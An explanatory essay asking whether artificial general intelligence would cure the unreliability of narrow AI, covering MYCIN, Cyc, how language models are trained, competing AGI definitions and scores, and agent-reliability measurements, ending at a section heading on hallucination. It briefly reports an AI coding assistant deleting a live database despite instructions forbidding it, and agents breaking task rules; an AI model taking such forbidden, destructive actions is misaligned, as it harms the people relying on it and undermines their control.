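# Artificial general intelligence as a proposed remedy for the limits of narrow AI, and whether it exists

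## Narrow and general AI, and the idea that generality would cure unreliability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute the exact threshold and whether any existing system has reached it. The usual contrast is with narrow AI, a system competent only at the kind of task its makers built or trained it for. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind products such as ChatGPT, fit neither category neatly. They answer questions on almost any subject but make mistakes that few people would make.

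Unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI in a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI developer Anthropic, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). This concern covered false statements, inaccuracies and the labour of checking for both. Many people expect AGI to remove the problem. They attribute the errors to narrowness and think a system with general intelligence would not invent facts, fail on unfamiliar cases or lose track of long tasks. The idea is at least forty years old and first arose in response to programs that had very little in common with LLMs.

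### A narrow system: MYCIN

MYCIN was a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It was an expert system, a program that holds specialists' knowledge of one field as explicit rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy used it as his main example in a lecture on what such programs lacked. McCarthy (1984) explained in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that each of MYCIN's rules had a pattern and an action, and that the program carried out the action when the pattern matched the facts in its database. The doctor answered a questionnaire, typing single words or stock phrases about the patient's age, symptoms, laboratory results and suspected organisms, and MYCIN recommended a course of antibiotics. When used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists in bacterial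 disease who worked under the same conditions.

MYCIN had entries only for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, and none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It never compared one patient's infection with another's, and McCarthy concluded that it would be difficult to modify it to learn from its experience.

MYCIN failed in two ways just outside its domain. Medicine came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a doctor who entered an unfamiliar bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". This was inconvenient, but the doctor could see that the program had failed. The second failure was worse because it was hidden. If a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient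 would most likely have died of cholera long before then. This advice looked no different from the program's good advice, so the safeguard was a physician who already knew that the diarrhoea needed treatment too.

### Large language models, weights, context windows and agents

Nobody writes rules of this kind for an LLM. An LLM is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, software first cuts a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The procedure shifts every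 weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this across the whole text.

The result is a network that continues text well. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, using sample answers, ratings of the network's own answers, and problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. The first stage rewards likely text, and likely text is often true, though not always. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, made this their central complaint: LLMs learn to be plausible, which is a different thing from being correct. (Doug Lenat built Cyc, the best-known attempt to give a computer common sense; Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of systems that rely on neural networks alone.)

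When training ends, the developer fixes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. The same weights process every user's questions until the developer releases a new version, and a user's correction does not change them. New information can reach the model only through its context window, the text it can take in at one time. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the model's own output. In many current products it holds several hundred thousand tokens, the length of a few books. The model can use a fact in the window even if that fact was not in its training data. Once the fact drops out of the window, it has no effect unless other software has stored it and puts it back.

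That other software is the harness, which supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory. A harness can also turn a model into an agent, which uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a file editor. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, repeating this until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Because an agent acts through tools, its errors can do more than put false text on a screen. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

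MYCIN fits the definition of narrow AI exactly, but an LLM does not. The first stage of an LLM's training teaches it only to predict text, which makes it narrower than MYCIN by that measure, yet people use it for a wider range of tasks than any other program ever sold. That breadth does not guarantee consistent performance. In 2023 ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. Examples like this date quickly, and developers have since replaced that model several times, but performance is still uneven. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), describes the "jagged nature of system capabilities", meaning that systems are superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others.

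Burnell and colleagues propose replacing a single verdict with a profile. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including reasoning, memory, learning and attention, and would give a system a percentile for each by comparing it with a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could score above nearly everyone in reasoning but below the median in learning, and neither "narrow" nor "general" would describe it well. The researchers would test whole systems, including tools, so the profile would describe the model and its harness together. They concede that this is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

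### Where the term AGI comes from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. As Burnell and colleagues quote him, he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The article had little influence on the field's vocabulary.

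The phrase spread from a second, independent invention. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause a quarrel, so he asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, proposed Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed the wrong word for the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used the term for a claim about machines having minds. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" and 2005.

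Gubrud's definition concerns what a system can do and where people can use it, while the book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues give it, also demands "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made. A system that met the book's definition would understand its own limits to some degree. Someone who expects AGI to be reliable may therefore be inferring this from the definition, and someone who doubts it may have a different definition in mind. Goertzel was wary of the word "general". He wrote that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, and that every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

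### General knowledge as the cure for brittle programs

McCarthy called MYCIN and similar programs "brittle", meaning that programmers could hardly extend them beyond their original scope and that the programs usually gave no sign when they had reached the limits of that scope. His remedy was common sense, which he had been urging on the field since 1958. His 1983 draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* states that many useful programs can do without common sense but general intelligence requires it, and that until programs have some, a human must judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

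In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy specified what was missing, chiefly knowledge of how events change situations. MYCIN's rules went from findings to treatment without a prognosis, so a doctor could not ask what would happen if the patient took penicillin. In cholera, the damaged intestines go on losing fluid while the antibiotic works on the bacteria, and a program has to represent both processes at once to predict that the fluid loss will kill the patient first. McCarthy called representing such concurrent events a major unsolved problem. He also doubted that rules were the right way to represent common sense knowledge. A person can use the fact that colliding objects make a noise to make a noise, avoid one, explain one, or foresee that a dog will hear an intruder on the gravel, whereas a production rule contains a fact only as part of one procedure.

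Progress was slow. In his *Turing lecture* McCarthy complained that no one knew how to make a general database of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. Lenat set out to build one. His project, Cyc, began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas, and moved in the 1990s to its own company, Cycorp.

The idea that generality would cure unreliability started from how people cope when their expertise fails. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) observed in *CYC* that people then fall back on more and more general knowledge, which is weaker but still better than nothing. This includes the content of an encyclopedia and what an encyclopedia takes for granted, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once. The rest, which they considered the least obvious part, is everything a person knows about unrelated fields,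 which becomes useful through analogy. For example, a doctor with no idea what to do next might think of the disease as an enemy in a war and ask how to contain it.

Cyc was meant to draw analogies mechanically. Each concept was a record with named slots, and the program could match the slots of one record with those of another. After matching bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons, it could look for gaps. If the database held a military rule about infiltrators who undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, Cyc could propose one and make most of the substitutions itself. Matching was also supposed to speed up learning, because a new fact is easier to add when the database already holds something similar. "The more we know, the more we can learn", its developers wrote. They planned to spend about a decade on the foundation.

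Four decades later, Cyc's knowledge base was very large, but the expected abilities had not followed. Liu, in *Cyc*, an essay presented as an obituary, counts 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence that they produced general intelligence. Lenat had expected that after enough manual entry Cyc would begin to read texts and run scientific experiments by itself, according to the extracts in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), and he repeatedly predicted a breakthrough. Cyc did have customers. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that a company named Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, with a chain of logical reasoning to justify each choice. Researchers elsewhere mostly ignored the system, possibly because they had no access to it, as *Building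 Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, describes Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, and regrets that so few people now working on AI know of Cyc.

Cyc's history counts against entering common sense by hand. It is weaker evidence against the idea that broad knowledge would cure brittleness, since Cyc never became a broad enough reasoner to test it. LLMs are a more direct test. They acquired from text much of the encyclopedic breadth that Lenat wanted, faster than he foresaw, yet in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still called them brittle. Breadth of knowledge was therefore either the wrong cure or an incomplete one. Lenat and Marcus took the second view and proposed joining an LLM to a reasoning system like Cyc. They admitted that a logic expressive enough for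 anything one can say in English runs much too slowly without special techniques, but they credited Cyc with having found those techniques.

### The argument in four steps

Their 2023 paper also gives the fullest account of what people now expect general intelligence to add. It lists sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, and the case for AGI as a remedy draws on four of its themes.

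The argument begins with the claim that a general system would know what it does not know. Lenat and Marcus ask for a system with an "accurate and realistic model" of its own knowledge and skill, so that it does not give a wild guess in the same tone as a well-supported answer. They had in mind cases like that of a physician who asked ChatGPT for its source and received a reference to a nonexistent article, attributed to real researchers and a real journal. In the DeepMind taxonomy, this self-knowledge falls under metacognition, which covers a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it.

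A general system would also transfer what it knows to cases unlike those it was trained on. This is nearly the same as the 1985 argument for Cyc, and Lenat and Marcus repeat it under the heading of analogy. They argue that much human reasoning draws on far-flung and superficially unrelated things, so a system has to know about a great many of them. Goertzel and Pennachin's book includes the same breadth in its requirement of success on complex problems "in a variety of contexts".

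A third expectation is that the system would notice and repair its errors. Lenat and Marcus point out that most of what anyone believes is true only by default, and that later information overturns some of it. A trustworthy system would revise its earlier conclusions and, where the stakes are high, tell the people who had relied on them. It would also stop during a task to check whether its tactic was working and whether another would work better. On a task of several hundred steps, such checking matters more than raw skill, because an uncaught early mistake spoils whatever the system builds on it.

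Finally, a general system would learn from the errors it had found. Lenat and Marcus want a system to analyse its work afterwards and improve its methods. They add that general knowledge should reduce the experience this requires. A person needs only modest experience to learn to clean a hotel room, while a robot of 2023 might need an enormous number of spills and accidents. Burnell and colleagues include learning among their ten faculties. This is the hardest of the four demands for an LLM with fixed weights, because anything it learns during a task is stored in the context window or the harness's files.

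The steps depend on one another. A system that cannot tell a sound answer from a guess will find few errors to repair and will keep few lessons, so a failure of self-knowledge weakens most of the chain. People also read more into this work than it claims. Lenat and Marcus specified abilities that a trustworthy general AI *should* have, but did not show that a system which matched people at most tasks *would* have them. Burnell and colleagues don't promise this either. They offer a way to test for it, and report large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Evidence is therefore thin for metacognition and learning, both of which the argument needs.

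### Capability and reliability

The main objection to the argument is that AI systems can become more capable without becoming much more reliable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who co-wrote the paper by Rabanser and colleagues, hold this view. Capability is what a system can do, at its best or on average, and reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it is capable of, within its instructions. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated the two separately. The Princeton group borrowed their categories to divide reliability into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when the wording, data format or tools change), predictability (stated confidence that matches results) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong).

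Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate is not enough to establish reliability. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successes when a task is run several times. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has a success rate of 90% and a consistency of 1, the maximum. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has the same success rate, but its consistency is 0.8², or 0.64. The first agent's owner can learn which task not to give it, while the second agent's owner has to check everything. An agent that fails every time is also perfectly consistent, and a program of fixed rules like MYCIN, which gives the same advice whenever a doctor enters the same facts, scores well however little it can do.

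Rabanser and colleagues applied twelve such measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of research questions that need web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service with refunds and changed bookings. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail on purpose. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steeply, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

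The detailed results are more mixed than that headline. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest ones broke the rules of the customer-service task less often. People who expect generality to cure unreliability would predict both gains. Discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse. A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. For example, if it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the mistakes. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to do a task.

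This evidence comes from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and a language model judged safety. Another harness might give different results. The most recent models in the sample were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so later systems may have broken the pattern. The results show that capability can improve faster than reliability, as it did over those two years, but not that it must.

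A defender of the remedy can reply that enough capability makes the distinction between capability and reliability redundant, an objection that Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The reply has some force, because an agent that succeeds at every task on every run also has a consistency of 1. But a perfect score covers only the tasks in the test, and an agent can finish a task correctly while overstepping its instructions on the way. If an agent is imperfect, how much unreliability people can tolerate depends on whether someone checks its work. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their faults because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be tolerable with that kind of review, but it would be unacceptable in a job where its output is the final action.

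## What counts as AGI, and whether reliability is part of it

Definitions of AGI variously measure the economic value of a system's work, the range and level of its performance, how fast it learns, or its results on tests that psychologists devised for people, so a system can meet one definition and fail another. In September 2026, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Some definitions also require some aspect of reliability, while others would count a system that makes serious errors as AGI.

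### Economic definitions and the Microsoft contract

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this standard and still be poor at the rest of that work. It could also outperform people on average while making rare, costly errors. Suppose a person's work on an insurance claim is worth $10 to the insurer and a system's work is worth $12, but the system makes an error that costs $10,000 on one claim in 10,000. Those errors cost an average of $1 per claim, which leaves $11, so the system still outperforms the person on average.

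The charter's definition covers reliability indirectly, because buyers pay less for work they have to check, and a system that needs constant supervision is hardly "highly autonomous". But it doesn't limit how severe an error can be. In the insurance example, the system meets the definition because its errors are rare, regardless of how badly they affect customers.

This definition had financial consequences for several years. In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license what it called its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) describes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The charter's wording was too vague to settle when that had happened. According to a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which Willison quotes, the companies had agreed that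 OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. As late as February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

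Under the latest terms, dated 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported that the clause was gone. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new statement of principles, published the same month, puts less weight on AGI than the charter did.

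The profit test had little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. The expert panel would have had to look at the systems themselves, but it would still have needed a standard to judge them by.

### Breadth, level and speed of learning

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, first presented in 2023, replaces the single threshold with two scales, performance and generality. Burnell and colleagues explain that it treats intelligence as continuous and requires an AGI to do well on both scales. The levels are based on percentiles of human performance. The two scales are independent. Musser gives the examples of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate. On this view, asking how well a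 system performs, and across how many tasks, is more informative than asking whether it is AGI.

In everyday use, the two scales have merged. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability. This may explain some of the hope that AGI will be reliable, because people who imagine a superintelligence will expect it to make fewer mistakes than humans do. A system that only matched human ability might also misremember things and be overconfident, as people are.

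François Chollet, the computer scientist behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, measures intelligence by learning rather than existing skill. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his 2019 definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for priors (what the designers built in), experience (how much practice or data the system had) and generalisation difficulty (how far the new tasks differ from the practice). If one program reaches a given standard at chess after a hundred games and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure, provided its designers gave it no head start. An AI system's skill after training on most of the internet is therefore weak evidence of its intelligence.

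Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since the field's early days, applies a similar standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better.

Chollet's definition addresses one of the failures people expect AGI to fix, since an efficient learner should cope better with unfamiliar cases. It doesn't address some of the others. For example, a system could master a new game in ten minutes and then confidently misstate one of its rules.

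### A score based on human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues start from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Their paper has more than thirty authors, including Gary Marcus.

To make the definition measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory over decades by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as memory or visual processing, which divides into narrower ones. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory. The researchers adapted it into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, where 100% means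 AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
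| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story shown the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a single stimulus | 3 | 3 |
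| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning, for example, come from full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, and half marks for induction. It got no marks for adapting to an unstated rule. The framework specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but graders have to use their own judgement and can reach different totals.

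Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, meaning they had no appreciable ability to retain new information between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI. They also warn against "capability contortions", workarounds that disguise such gaps. A very long context window can temporarily substitute for lasting memory, but it is expensive and, they argue, fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of material. Web search can likewise compensate for a model's unreliable recall of facts without fixing it.

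The researchers acknowledge that the total depends on their choices to weight the ten scores equally, use example tasks in English, and leave out physical skills. They recommend publishing all ten scores because a system could total 90% and still be unable to store long-term memories. Both models predate the systems of 2026, so their totals illustrate the method better than they describe the current state of AI.

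### One zero among ten abilities

The 57% for GPT-5 is an arithmetic mean, so ten extra points in mathematics would make up for ten missing points in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that some abilities are indispensable, so strength in others should not make up for their absence. He notes that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory, and learning needs lasting storage.

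A geometric mean is stricter. For ten scores, it is the tenth root of their product. Written as fractions, GPT-5's scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their arithmetic mean is 0.57, but their geometric mean is zero because one of the scores is zero. If storage rose from 0 to 0.3 and nothing else changed, the arithmetic mean would rise only to 0.60, but the geometric mean would rise to 0.54.

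Fourati did not want to choose between these two extremes, so he used a family of averages that contains both. For *n* scores and a number *p*, the average is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores even more. For a system that scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another, the three results are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18. Fourati's measure is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. A system with ten equal scores gets the same result at every value of *p*, while an uneven system ends up well below its arithmetic mean.

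By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, one point above the total in the table. GPT-5's result falls from 58% at *p* = 1 to 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0, and roughly zero at *p* = −0.5. The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handled zero scores. The true geometric mean is zero, but he replaced each zero with one millionth to keep the calculation working, so each one multiplies the mean by the tenth root of one millionth, about 0.25, instead of by zero. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. The headline figure of 24% is much less sensitive to this choice.

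Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the test and his measure use unrelated scales, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced a different match. His argument about indispensable abilities is stronger, but it needs a list of those abilities. A deaf mathematician would score zero for auditory processing and so have a geometric mean of zero, although she clearly has general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues allow for such cases when they write that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

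Averaging can also hide unreliability, depending on the level at which it is done. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points for memory retrieval into six for fluency and four for avoiding hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. GPT-5 received four points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucination, so its 40% for retrieval in the ten-score profile conceals a complete failure on hallucination. When Fourati averaged geometrically within each ability, GPT-5's retrieval score fell to almost nothing, and its reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if he ignored the weights. Even a strict overall measure can miss a particular failure if an earlier average has hidden it, so anyone concerned about that failure has to look at its own score.

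Fourati uses "coherence" to mean balance between abilities. This differs from the consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured, because a system with ten equal scores could still succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next.

### DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by keeping the ten scores separate. Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and suppressing unsuitable responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, though they say this still needs empirical confirmation.

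Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that the system cannot have seen the answers during training. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators turn the results into the percentiles that make up the system's profile.

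The human sample is the main advance over the score by Hendrycks and colleagues, who define their standard as a well-educated adult but do not report testing such adults on their tasks. A percentile also shows how demanding a claim of AGI is. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample in each, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to perform well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that. They do not say which of these profiles would count as AGI, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical.

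This framework only partly accounts for reliability. Metacognition is one of its ten faculties, so a system that could not monitor its own thinking would show a weakness. But when a system produces "wildly different results" on repeated runs of a task, Burnell and colleagues count the variation as noise that makes its true ability harder to estimate. If an agent succeeds in six runs out of ten, more runs could establish its 60% success rate more precisely, but the agent would remain as erratic as before. Rabanser and colleagues instead count the variation as a result in itself.

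The framework also leaves out propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. These include its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values. Burnell and colleagues say that propensities will significantly affect a system's safety and reliability and need separate tests. They add that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a system in its intended job. An AI system could therefore reach the 99th percentile on every faculty and still be unsuitable for work that requires it to stay within its instructions.

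### When reliability is true by definition

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues includes reliability more explicitly than the others discussed here. One of their example questions asks for the key strategy behind Napoleon's victorious South African campaign. Napoleon never fought there, so a model has to point this out instead of inventing a strategy. Another part of the score, under long-term storage, requires a system to remember a user's corrections and apply them without a reminder.

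Only a score of 100% counts as AGI under this definition, so a system that invents facts as GPT-5 did cannot qualify. Even with full marks for everything else, it would score 96%. "AGI will not hallucinate" is therefore true by definition. No observation could refute it, because anyone who found a highly capable system that hallucinated would conclude that the system was not yet AGI. So it gives a hospital or a law firm no reason to expect the next model to make fewer false statements than the present one.

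The expectation that generality will bring reliability can be tested only by measuring generality without reliability and checking whether the two improve together. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 allow a small test. Without the four points for avoiding hallucination, the total rose from 27 to 57 out of 96, while the score for avoiding hallucination stayed at zero. The test compares only two models on a coarse scale, and GPT-5 may have hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without earning a point. Still, it shows that a system can become much more general by this measure while a failure that people expect generality to cure remains serious. The comparison by Rabanser and colleagues is better evidence because it covered more models and measured reliability separately from accuracy.

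Even the strictest of these definitions guarantees only part of what people want from a reliable system. An agent could have all ten abilities, avoid every false statement and remember every correction, but still give different answers on different days or delete a database it had no permission to touch.

A defender of the inclusive definition can answer that an unreliable system should not be called AGI. People who constantly invent facts have something wrong with their minds, so it seems odd to say that a machine that does the same has human-level intelligence. This is a reasonable argument about how to use the term, but adopting the definition makes AGI harder to reach and does not show how to build a system that meets the added requirement of reliability.

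### The case against AGI as a target

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, think researchers should give up AGI as a goal. They argue that human intelligence, the usual model for AGI, is not general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving about and recognising objects, and they think their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, yet a programmer can now fairly easily write a much stronger chess program. By that standard, the paper suggests, Carlsen is good at chess only in comparison with other people.

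They hold that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject the existing ones on these grounds. They consider the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it calls a human range of abilities general. They reject OpenAI's definition because a test of "most economically valuable work" would need an ever-growing list of tasks. They consider definitions that cover every computable task infeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. It states that no learning method is best for every possible problem, since the assumptions that help a method on some problems make it worse on others.

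The objection to Hendrycks and colleagues is more about the word "general" than the measurement. Evaluators can compare a machine with a well-educated adult whether or not that adult is general in any deeper sense. The theorem counts against claims of universal ability, but none of the definitions based on human performance requires it.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without those limits.

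A more practical reply is that people are the only available reference, or, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, the "only existing example" of general intelligence. A test of intelligence needs a set of tasks and a standard for good results, and decades of research on people supply both. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance can be a useful comparison early on, but they think relying on it draws attention away from valuable tasks that people cannot do.

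They instead propose aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. The proposal resembles Chollet's definition, though they reject his comparison with people and his use of the word "general". But the first half of their own definition still uses people as the standard, and the second half depends on which tasks are useful, which the paper doesn't settle. An evaluator would also have to choose tasks on which to measure the speed of learning, so the proposal still faces a form of the ever-growing list problem.

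The paper's advice to specialise contradicts the idea that generality would cure unreliability. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with limited resources, a system devoted to one task will usually do it better than one that must also do many others. Their main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which was accurate because it was designed and trained for that single problem. For medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, they recommend building the strongest possible specialist systems and, where necessary, engineering a way for them to work together.

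This would probably reduce errors on the cases each specialist was built for. But MYCIN was also a strong specialist, and its advice on cholera was dangerous because it could not detect cases outside its competence. A collection of specialists would need a component that decides which one should handle a case and detects when none can. That component would need to have some knowledge of every field the specialists cover, and enough knowledge of what lies outside those fields to identify cases that belong to none of them.

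## Invented facts, and what general intelligence would add

In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

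Answers like these are called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to both main stages of training. The first stage, text prediction, produces some errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could remove many of them, but developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

### Judging a statement and producing one

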